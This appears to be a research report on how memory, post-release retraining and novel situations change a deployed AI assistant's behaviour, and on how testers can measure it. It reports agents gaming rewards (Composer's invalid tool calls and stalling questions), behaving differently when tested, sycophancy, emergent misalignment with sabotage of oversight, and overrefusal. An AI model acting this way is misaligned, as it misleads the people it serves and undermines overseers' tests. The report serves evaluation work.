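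When agents added to their notes as they worked, attack success rose sharply at first and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting level. In a longer run of more than 800 steps with Qwen3-32B, attack success climbed slowly from about 52% to just over 55%. That climb is hard to distinguish from a plateau, because with 657 test cases each measurement has a standard error of nearly 2 points. Either way, a straight line drawn through the first few measurements would have predicted far too much later change.

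An agent in real use will also meet harmful requests, and may store how it dealt with them. Zhao and colleagues simulated this by adding notes from 50 harmful tasks. When the notes recorded only successful execution, attack success kept rising. When they recorded refusals, or a mixture of the two, attack success rose much less, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too much. On a probe set of only harmful requests, this would have counted as an improvement. The office therefore needs to include routine tasks among its probes, or it could mistake an assistant that refuses too much for a safer one.

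### Assistants that remember their users

Notes about people can change an assistant's behaviour as much as notes about tasks can. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, studied what happens when a personal assistant knows its user well and the user asks for something harmful. In one example, a user whose stored conversations include hiking trips makes a dangerous request about fire. The assistant takes it for a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions. Guo and colleagues call this intent legitimation. It happens even though everything in the memory is true and nobody has tampered with it.

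They tested five memory systems with five models and included a version of each model without memory. Every combination became less safe on average:

| Harmful answers, % | No memory | Mem0 | A-Mem | MemOS | MemU | LDAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 27.1 | 24.5 | 28.1 | 29.3 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 26.8 | 29.7 | 28.7 | 28.5 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 19.9 | 20.9 | 23.2 | 24.9 | 23.0 |
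| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 14.0 | 22.2 | 18.5 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 21.4 | 28.6 | 26.2 | 28.7 | 30.9 |

Guo and colleagues summarise these results as increases of 15.8% to 243.7%. Because these figures are relative, they make the models look more different than they are once they have a memory. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest relative increase partly because it started from only 9%. With MemU, DeepSeek-V3.2 and both GPT-4o models reached 28% to 30%.

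Memory made little difference in some categories. On requests that threatened somebody's privacy, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers 8% of the time without memory and between 5.6% and 9.4% with it, and three of the five memory systems made Qwen3-235B safer. But the stored conversations in that test contained no personal identifiers, and Guo and colleagues point out that the privacy risk depends partly on whether the memory contains any.

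The subject of the memories mattered more than their number. When Guo and colleagues added conversations about a single theme, such as money worries, harmful answers increased mainly for requests on that theme. The effect was largest for a fictional user who had lost close family members and relied on the assistant emotionally, and much smaller for one who mostly discussed daily routines. A probe set written before release can therefore miss the risk from a particular memory, because nobody knew then what the memory would be about. The office could keep its original probes for comparison and add new ones on subjects its assistant has since taken notes on, as long as it also runs the new ones against the old snapshots.

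In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on more ordinary requests, placing lists of stored facts directly in the models' instructions. They looked for leakage, in which a fact from one part of a user's life distorts an answer about another, and sycophancy, in which the model defers to a stored belief when the question calls for an objective answer. The median model failed 53% of the leakage tests and 97.8% of the sycophancy tests.

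Those rates are high partly because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memory and question that reliably caused failure. Their scoring also raised the rates, because each model answered three times per test and a single bad answer counted as a failure. If the three answers to a given test are independent draws, a score of 53% means that between 22% and 53% of single answers were bad, and a score of 97.8% means that at least 72% were. The single-answer rate is more relevant to an office whose staff read only one answer.

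The controls give better evidence that memory causes the failures. When Pulipaka and colleagues randomly swapped the memories between the leakage tests, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Switching memory off also substantially reduced sycophancy. Some models did much better than the median. GPT-5.2 failed on only 4% of the leakage tests, but it still failed on 59% of the sycophancy tests.

PersistBench gives the model the whole list of facts, so it doesn't test how an agent chooses what to retrieve. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, therefore tested Mem0, A-Mem, MemOS and OpenClaw as working systems. Memory roughly doubled the rate of sycophancy failures. It had a far larger effect on what they call tool-call drift, in which a user's personal trait changes how an agent carries out an unrelated job. For example, an assistant that has noted its user's impatience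 may choose laxer safety settings in a professional workflow. The average failure rate on these tests rose from 5.1% without memory to over 50% with it. An office that checked only the assistant's written answers would miss this change.

### Differences between memory designs

The findings on summaries conflict. Al-Tawaha and colleagues conclude that designs which often retrieve summaries tend to cause more violations, because a summary can merge details from separate contexts, as in the severance case. Guo and colleagues found that safety fell least with Mem0 for four of the five models, which they attribute to its more abstract memories. They saw larger losses with systems that store detailed episodes.

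Both could be right, since a merged summary can create a false promise and a vivid episode can make a harmful request look innocent. But the evidence against summaries is weak. In the tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, one of the designs whose violation rate climbed steeply stores no summaries. Another, Generative Agents, is one of their two examples of a design that often retrieves summaries, but it scores only 0.15 out of 1 on their own measure of how often it does.

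The evidence that breadth of retrieval matters is more consistent. The short-term memory did comparatively little harm in all three of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' settings, and Zhao and colleagues found that retrieving fewer notes was safer. Pulipaka and colleagues varied the breadth directly by passing on only memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0% to 60% cut the average leakage failure rate from 50% to zero and the sycophancy rate from 88% to 14%. It also made the memory nearly useless, as the failure rate on questions that needed a stored fact rose from 20% to 97%.

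A low violation rate can mean that a system barely uses its memory. In PersistBench, GPT-4o failed on 13% of the leakage tests but on 53% of the questions where memory would have helped. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 18% of the leakage tests but on only 2% of those questions. Zhang and colleagues report that a small filter between the memory and the model can reduce harm without making memory less useful. With GPT-4o-mini on OpenClaw, their filter cut leakage from 27% to 3.5%, while the score on a separate test of memory use rose slightly.

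### When the agent decides what to save

In PersistBench the testers wrote the memories, but a working agent usually writes its own. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent saves a user's dubious claim and relies on it later. In one case, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and recommends a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent records this as the user's preference. In a new session, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client and doesn't mention the method. In the guide, the agent tells the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

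The experiment covered 16 models on two agent platforms, with 1,600 tasks for each combination. Each task consisted of a five-turn chat, then three neutral follow-up questions. The experimenters erased the conversation in between, so the claim could reach the follow-up only through the agent's own notes. Agents relied on the claim in their later answers in 68.1% of runs where they had saved it, compared with 35.6% where they had not. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it.

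The 32.5-point gap may overstate the effect of the notes, because the agents chose what to save. An agent is probably more likely to save a claim it would have gone along with anyway. Removing the note and asking the same questions again, as in step 4 of the probe procedure, would avoid this problem.

Mao and colleagues came close to doing so with one model, MiniMax-M3. Editing the stored note lowered the failure rate from 36.3% to 30.3% on one platform and from 37.9% to 31.6% on the other. These reductions were small because the model had saved the claim in only about 23% of runs. If a saved note raised a run's failure rate by 32.5 points, all the notes together would account for about 7 points of the overall rate, and editing removed most of that. A strong instruction not to save anything lowered the failure rate to that of runs without a saved claim.

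Newer models failed less often. GPT-6-Sol failed in 15% of runs on one platform and 13% on the other, compared with 71% and 53% for GPT-5.5. But a saved note still more than doubled the newer models' failure rate. The platform could matter as much as the model. GLM-5.1 failed in 70% of runs on Hermes-Agent but only 21% on OpenClaw, while MiniMax-M2.7 failed in 37% on Hermes-Agent and 76% on OpenClaw. An office that moves its assistant to another platform therefore needs new tests, even if it keeps the same model and notes.

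Measuring how often a model fails requires running the follow-up questions, not just counting saved claims. On OpenClaw, MiniMax-M2.7 saved the claim in only 30% of runs but failed in 76%. Even if every run with a saved claim failed, about two-thirds of the others must have failed too. In those runs, the questions alone were enough to draw out the bad answer, so deleting notes would not have helped.

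When a long job outgrows an agent's context, the agent can summarise its progress so that a fresh instance can continue. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that summaries by its agents had passed problematic instructions to the instance that took over the work. Such a summary is stored memory, even though users don't see or request it. A tester can save it, give it to fresh instances along with a fixed set of probes, and compare their behaviour with that of instances given only the original task.

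## Measuring how training after release changes behaviour

Training after release can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change, because it changes the weights, which the assistant uses for every answer. A stored note can change an answer only when the assistant retrieves it. A tester can measure the effect of training in the same way as the effect of notes, by saving the old and new versions and running the same probes on both. Choosing the probes is harder, because the tester can't tell from the subject of the training which other behaviours it will affect.

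Suppose the developer of the office assistant retrains the model on users' reactions to its email drafts. (This case and all the office's numbers below are invented.) Probes about email would show whether the drafts improved, but the office would also need to know whether the new model still refuses to send payroll data outside the firm and still asks before moving a meeting.

### What learns from its users at the end of 2026

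Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases new versions of its Tab model throughout the day. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, and learns from which suggestions people accept. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. One model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users doing the same amount of work would have accepted about as many suggestions as before, and someone tracking only that total would have missed the change.

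*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor trains it with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and runs the new version through test suites. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the new version to users. Each cycle takes about five hours.

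New versions are released often, but each is checked first, so this process differs from a model that changes while people are using it. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether a person approves each version. If a program alone decides, the process is close to continual learning, but the tests still provide some evidence about every version.

That evidence can miss slow change. Suppose a developer tests each version on 2,000 tasks, the mistake rate starts at 1%, and every update adds 0.1 percentage points. Two test runs of that size typically differ by about 0.3 points by chance, so a comparison with the previous version would rarely detect the increase. After 30 updates, which would take less than a week at Cursor's fastest pace, the mistake rate would be 4%. A comparison with the original release would usually detect the increase after seven or eight updates.

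Tests can also measure the wrong thing. Cursor used to discard training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples brought no penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since the reward depended partly on the edits it made. Cursor saw through monitoring that the number of edits was falling, and changed the reward. The share of edits that users keep, one of Cursor's measures of success, could have risen during this time, because Composer was avoiding the edits most likely to fail.

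In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, research lead for Composer 2, says the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the simulated one. Testing in simulated environments before release can therefore also miss how the model behaves in real use.

Other companies describe supervised retraining as continual learning. Datawizz (2026) sells "Continuous Learning", which turns production data into training data and checks each update before rollout. The company describes the feature as configurable and "not always-on". RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a more automatic loop for a coding assistant, in which the model trains on users' acceptances and rejections, then goes back online to collect more.

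Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes Google's research system Titans, in which a small memory module updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, divides a network into parts that update at different speeds. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* reports that the Nested Learning prototype, Hope, did better than a standard model on several benchmarks, but IBM's Gabe Goodhart cautioned that the results do not solve forgetting.

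*An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, November 2026) reports on a 27-billion-parameter model that examined its failed maths answers and edited its own weights. Its accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points on 490 new problems. This figure covers only maths, so it doesn't measure how the edit affected other behaviour.

These developments are mixed evidence for some well-known predictions. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle that would take more than a few years to overcome. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August that the problem might be easier than it looked. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

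If frequent retraining on user feedback counts as a solution, companies already had one. Douglas's prediction looks much weaker if a solution means a general model that keeps learning new skills in its weights during use without losing old ones. Neither Cursor's updates nor the self-editing model meets that standard. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* reports that in March 2026 Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik still described deployed systems as dependent on people to retrain them. It is too early to judge Patel's prediction, and Amodei gave no date that anyone could check.

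### Why an update reaches beyond its target

Training changes whichever weights help lower the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. A model has no separate set of weights for each behaviour, so those weights also contribute to other answers.

Call the weights θ, the loss on the trained task L_A and the loss on some other behaviour L_B. The gradient ∇L_A lists how strongly L_A responds to each weight. One training step of size η changes the weights by −η∇L_A, so for a small step the other loss changes by roughly

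ΔL_B ≈ −η (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

When the dot product is positive, similar changes to the weights would lower both losses, so training on A also strengthens B, even if no one intends it to. When the product is negative, training on A weakens B. B stays unchanged to a first approximation only when the product is zero, and a model has far too many behaviours for that to hold for all of them. The gradients also change as the weights do, so a calculation made at release won't stay valid through a long series of updates.

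In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this sharing inside models by comparing internal activity before and after training on a narrow task. The changes in activity on training questions overlapped moderately to strongly with the changes on unrelated test questions.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad output makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. The dataset consisted of 6,000 ordinary coding requests with answers that contained security flaws but didn't mention them or express any harmful intent.

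Betley and colleagues then asked questions unrelated to code. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that about 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, ranging from misogyny to wanting to destroy humanity. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 but 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. A forecaster therefore can't apply a single misalignment rate to every model trained on the same data.

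Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and showed that it doesn't depend on code. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

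Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, which is closer to what Cursor does. The model, o3-mini, wrote its own answers, and a grader rewarded the wrong ones. Misalignment grew during training and was stronger in versions of o3-mini without safety training. Safety training had made little difference when models learned from examples they hadn't written themselves. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own outputs. If they are right, two products whose models start out behaving differently could change in different ways, even with the same learning method and the same users.

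Their explanation is that a model learns many personas, or consistent characters, from the text in its original training data. A character who gives malicious advice makes wrong answers more likely, so training on wrong answers strengthens that character, along with the rest of its behaviour. Wang and colleagues found an internal pattern associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination.

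The training method can matter as much as the data. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code in two ways. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small number of added ones. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced a rate above 20%, so neither method is safe in general. The experiments cover one family of models, and some used a single training run.

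The amount of bad data matters too. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared with 25% bad health advice but needed 75% insecure code. Smaller shares may still be unsafe, since their tests could have missed some misalignment. The effect was easy to reverse. After training on 120 examples of secure code, the misaligned model gave only one doubtful answer in the tests. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, but it left the model more likely to write insecure code than training on secure code did. A model that answers broad questions normally may therefore still have the original bad habit.

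In Wang and colleagues' more realistic experiment, the change in behaviour was harder to detect. They trained models to cheat on real programming tasks, much as Composer learned to avoid penalties. These models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but became more likely to deceive, make things up and sabotage oversight. A probe set designed around the dramatic answers in the first experiments would have missed these changes.

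### Flattery and goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's updates show that training on ordinary data can have side effects at full scale, even when nobody intends to produce bad behaviour. The first example is the overly agreeable version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

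The new version did well on the standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and released it. The A/B test could not show whether the testers were right, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had gone into the reward. If a model is trained to please people and then tested on whether they are pleased, flattery will look like an improvement. A useful check needs at least one measure that was not used in training.

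The second case developed much more slowly. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for an optional personality called Nerdy. The reward for that personality favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

ChatGPT's Nerdy setting accounted for only 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere. The reward applied only to Nerdy, but when OpenAI compared samples during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. The habit had spread to other settings from a much lower starting point. A tester who saw only the difference in rates could have wrongly concluded that the problem was confined to Nerdy.

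OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but mentions of goblins became more common again in GPT-5.5, which never offered it. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its training examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. When developers reuse a model's outputs as training data, a habit can persist after the reward and the product feature that caused it are gone.

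Both cases involved separate releases, so neither shows fully automatic learning. But they do show why the office should test requests that an update wasn't aimed at. If the developer rewards friendlier emails, the office should also check whether its assistant's legal summaries have changed in tone and whether the assistant has become less likely to point out a mistake. When a behaviour is rare, small relative changes in it are hard to detect, so tests for it may need many more repetitions.

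### Agents that improve themselves

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that change through practice. They examined changes in each agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps in its work). Only changes in the model alter the weights.

Shao and colleagues tested models that generate their own training tasks. One invented and solved coding problems, and another practised computer tasks it had failed. Safety declined in all the models that generated their own training data, even though some of the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Two models were tested every ten steps over 200 steps of training, and their safety declined gradually. The agent that practised computer tasks also stopped refusing some harmful requests and lost its caution about phishing sites. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only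 from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before it trained on its own tasks.

The results for memory and workflow include clear comparisons on harmful coding requests:

| Harmful coding requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Memory: agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory: attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow: agent refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Workflow: attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% |

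In the memory test, the agent had stored strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. In the workflow test, an automated search had spent 20 rounds looking for a better way to solve programming problems. It settled on writing three solutions, then combining them or choosing one. The selection step in this seemingly harmless workflow favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request could also be the most dangerous.

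In a separate memory experiment, Shao and colleagues followed a customer-service agent through 100 simulated conversations. Its safety was steady until round 60, when it dropped sharply. The logs contain a plausible cause. Shortly before the drop, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers used only ten test requests at each checkpoint.

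If safety falls a little with each training step, a run of recent tests can help estimate how safe the agent will be after the next few steps. But steady results give little warning if one rewarded mistake can change the agent's strategy.

To study tools, Shao and colleagues gave agents two related tasks in each of 25 cases. The agent could make a tool for the first task and reuse it for the second, where a security problem might arise. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second attempts were unsafe, and the worst model's rate was 76%. In another test, agents examined 371 samples of public software with malicious code hidden inside, and the best model refused only 7.28% of them. These results show that self-made and borrowed tools are risky, but neither test included a before-and-after comparison, so we can't tell how much learning changed the agents' behaviour.

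Simple instructions helped in some tests. Telling the memory agent to treat past experience as reference material cut successful attacks from 20.6% to 13.1%. Explicitly telling one model to check borrowed software for safety raised its refusals from 7.28% to 69%. Shao and colleagues tried fixes for the model, memory and workflow, but none fully restored the earlier level of safety.

### Forgetting and KL divergence

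An update can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses existing abilities as it trains on something new. Forecasters want to know how much a model has forgotten without testing everything it could once do, because there is no clear limit to what that would include.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose a shortcut that needs only examples of the new task. It uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one spread of answers has moved from another. If z₀ is the state before training and z₁ the state after it, the divergence for an input x is

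KL = Σ_y p(y | z₀, x) · ln[p(y | z₀, x) / p(y | z₁, x)]

For each answer the old model could give, this measure takes the logarithm of the old model's probability divided by the new model's. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the old model's probability for that answer. Answers that have become more likely lower the average, but it is never below zero, and it equals zero only when both models give every answer the same probability. Shenfeld and colleagues average the result over inputs from the new task.

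Suppose the office assistant used to open 90% of its emails with "Dear" and 10% with "Hi". If retraining changes the split to 85% and 15%, the KL divergence is about 0.01. If the split becomes 50% and 50%, the divergence is about 0.37. KL divergence measures how much behaviour changed, not whether it improved, so a large improvement and a large deterioration can have the same value.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers, even when both reached the same score on the new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up objects. They trained dozens of versions with different settings. They measured the language model's forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including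 tests of general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

They argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it starts from answers the model already gives and makes the successful ones more likely, while supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards answers it would hardly ever have given. To test this, they built a small image-recognition task for which they could calculate the set of correct answers closest to the old model's behaviour. Supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so how far the model moved from its old behaviour mattered more than which training method was used.

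In the small task, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this lower figure to noisy measurements, and acknowledge that nobody knows whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. A straight line would then explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. In some comparisons, a larger KL divergence did not come with more forgetting. In both studies, reinforcement learning tended to cause less forgetting, but the results differ on how much a tester can infer from KL divergence alone.

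KL divergence is a good way for a forecaster to decide which new version needs closer testing. A developer that keeps the old model can calculate it at every checkpoint and compare the result with forgetting measured after earlier updates. The value doesn't show which ability has worsened. The benchmarks in *RL's Razor* mostly measure capabilities, so a low value is weak evidence that refusals or honesty have stayed the same. The office itself probably couldn't calculate KL divergence, because that requires the probabilities behind the model's answers, including those of a version the developer may have withdrawn.

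Forgetting isn't inevitable. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, scores on the old benchmarks barely fell as reinforcement learning improved the new skill. They also cite earlier work in which larger models and more pretraining data reduced forgetting, but Transformer mentions evidence that larger language models may forget more. Model size alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a model will forget.

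Small updates can also help preserve a model's existing capabilities. Drake and Eberstadt cite an earlier comparison in which LoRA usually learned less about a new subject than full fine-tuning but preserved more performance elsewhere. In their own experiment with insecure code, however, LoRA caused more broad misalignment than full fine-tuning did. An update can preserve a model's capabilities while changing its propensities, so the two need to be measured separately.

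Developers can also use replay, which mixes old training material with the new so that the model keeps practising its earlier tasks. This requires storing or regenerating the old material and training on it again. Replay most directly protects behaviour that appears in the replayed examples. If those examples contain plenty of programming but few cases where the model should refuse, good programming scores after an update are weak evidence that the model still refuses when it should.

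### From one round of training to many

Most of the evidence on emergent misalignment and forgetting comes from a single round of fine-tuning. It shows that training on one task can change behaviour on another. Continual updates make the same kind of weight changes, so this effect is much more likely to carry over to them than the measured rates are.

Betley and colleagues' training examples were all bad, while users give a mixture of good, bad and ambiguous feedback. That should weaken the effect, and ordinary good examples may undo some of the damage, as 120 examples did in Wang and colleagues' study. But a product's reward can favour the same mistake in every cycle, so later updates may strengthen it instead of correcting it. The model's own outputs can also enter the next round of training, as happened with the goblins. Testing a single update can't show whether these influences will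 level off or keep growing.

Shao and colleagues' self-training experiments are closer to continual learning because they follow repeated updates, but they use small models on narrow tasks for a few hundred steps. Cursor's process is closer to real use, but the published results focus on user satisfaction and code edits. Neither shows how fast behaviour generally drifts in a product that millions of people use.

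Frequent updates also leave little time to learn about any one version. Suppose the office gives its assistant 100 tasks a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and the developer replaces the model every five hours. Each version would handle about 21 tasks. If each version made mistakes on 1% of tasks, about four in five would be replaced before making one. To estimate the mistake rate, the office would have to combine results from many versions, and the estimate's accuracy would depend on how much those versions differ.

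## Predicting behaviour in situations unlike any tested

A probe set can show that two versions of an assistant behave alike, but only on the inputs it contains. Sooner or later the office in the invented example will give its assistant a kind of task that nobody thought to test, and even a frozen system with a long clean record may then do something unexpected. The Singapore branch was a mild case, because the tests had included time-zone tasks and the office only had to give them more weight. If a client's AI agent starts negotiating meeting times with the assistant, the office has no test result to reweight. (All numbers for the office are again invented.)

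### What makes a situation novel

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme on this problem called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). In its announcement, DARPA (2019) pointed out that AI systems could beat the best human players at chess and Go, where the rules never change, but adapted badly to an enemy's surprise moves, changing weather or unfamiliar ground. The programme began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020). It has since ended.

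DARPA's call for proposals defined a novel situation as one that violates a stated or unstated assumption in the agent's model of the world around it, including other agents and how they interact. Kejriwal and Thomas, who built one of the programme's test environments, call this definition good but very broad in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025).

An input can be unusual without being novel in this sense. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a chief executive's salary, which is far from everyone else's in the company but surprises nobody who knows what chief executives earn. The paper also treats novelty as relative to the agent, so the same object can be new to one agent and familiar to another. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in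 General Environments* (2023) instead defines novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent knows.

The agent-relative definition picks out the right situations for predicting behaviour, but using it requires knowing what the agent assumes. That was feasible for some SAIL-ON agents, which kept explicit tables of rents and dice probabilities, but nobody can write out the assumptions of a large language model. Its training data also describes a great many offices, so a task missing from the tests may still be familiar to it. The environment-based definition is easier to apply. The office can list how next month's work will differ from the test tasks without knowing how the assistant works internally, although many of those differences won't affect the assistant's behaviour.

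Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, turned the idea into mathematics. Let E be the set of world states the agent has met so far, and let D(w, w′) measure how different two states are for the purposes of the task. A new state w′ is a world novelty if

min D(w, w′) > δ, taking the minimum over every w in E

so even the most similar past state differs from the new one by more than a threshold δ. Applying the same test to what the agent perceives gives observation novelty. Agent novelty occurs when the agent itself fails to match its input to anything it knows, or flags the input as new.

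A situation can change without an AI system detecting the change or responding to it. For example, an AI assistant may keep emailing someone who has left the firm. If her mailbox still accepts messages, the assistant has no evidence of the change, which Boult and colleagues call imperceptible novelty. If her mailbox starts returning error messages and the assistant keeps writing to her, the novelty is visible but ignored.

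Boult and colleagues measure how much a novelty harms performance separately, as regret, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action. In their example, CartPole, a simulated agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A near-optimal agent planned each push with fixed assumptions about gravity, the pole's length and the strength of its push. When they changed gravity or the strength of the push within reasonable limits, the agent predicted the cart's movement wrongly but balanced the pole just as well. When they added a steady sideways force on the cart, performance fell, and it fell further as the force grew.

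The sideways force did damage because it changed which push was the right one. This suggests that, in the office, whether a new situation changes the correct action matters more than how strange it looks. A client who writes in verse is very unlike the test data, but the correct meeting time stays the same. A new rule that invoices above a certain sum need a second signature may alter only one line in a policy document, but it makes the assistant's usual action wrong.

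### Eight levels of novelty

A SAIL-ON working group sorted novelties by the part of the world that changes. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) sets out the resulting hierarchy. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a simulated jet that must destroy an ammunition store guarded by missile launchers.

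| Level | What is new | Example with the jet | Invented example in the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without goals of their own | A civilian town near the target | A file format the assistant has never opened |
| Agents | People or systems with goals | Launchers with a longer range | A client's AI agent starts writing to the assistant |
| Actions | What outside agents do | Launchers become mobile | Clients book by voice message |
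| Relations | Fixed links between things | A sensor breaks and sends nothing | Two departments merge their calendars |
| Interactions | How things affect each other | A sensor sends false data | Two assistants keep rescheduling each other's meetings |
| Rules | Constraints on everyone | Every order to fire takes effect late | Invoices need a second signature |
| Goals | What outside agents want | Launchers hunt the jet instead of guarding the store | A supplier's hijacked account asks for bank details |
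| Events | Changes that no agent directly caused | An enemy jet appears partway through | A storm closes the airport |

The levels of novelty are ordered from single things to the whole environment, but Chadwick and colleagues warn that novelty at a higher level isn't necessarily harder to detect or cope with. Some novelties fit several levels.

The office can use the hierarchy as a checklist. An invented test set of 2,000 ordinary tasks will probably contain many variations in objects and none in other people's goals, and adding a few tasks at each neglected level takes little work. The checklist can't cover every novelty, though. Boult and colleagues argue that any procedure for generating novelties leaves some out, because it can generate only a closed set of worlds.

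### Detecting, characterising and accommodating

SAIL-ON divided an agent's response to novelty into three tasks. Liu and colleagues explain them with a robot that greets hotel guests by name. When a stranger comes in, the robot has to detect that it doesn't know the face. It then has to characterise the newcomer. A person with luggage is probably a guest, one without may be a police officer, and a moving object that isn't a person may be a dog. Finally, the robot has to accommodate the novelty by asking a guest's name, leaving an officer alone or telling staff about a dog.

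Someone predicting the robot's behaviour needs to know at which point it is likely to fail. An agent that doesn't detect a change carries on as before, so its behaviour is easy to predict even though it performs poorly. In the simulation Chadwick and colleagues describe, the launchers' range grows beyond what the agent is used to, but the agent keeps sending aircraft, which are shot down. An agent that detects a change but mischaracterises it will act in a way that suits a different situation. The best guess is that it will do what it does in the familiar situation most like the new one.

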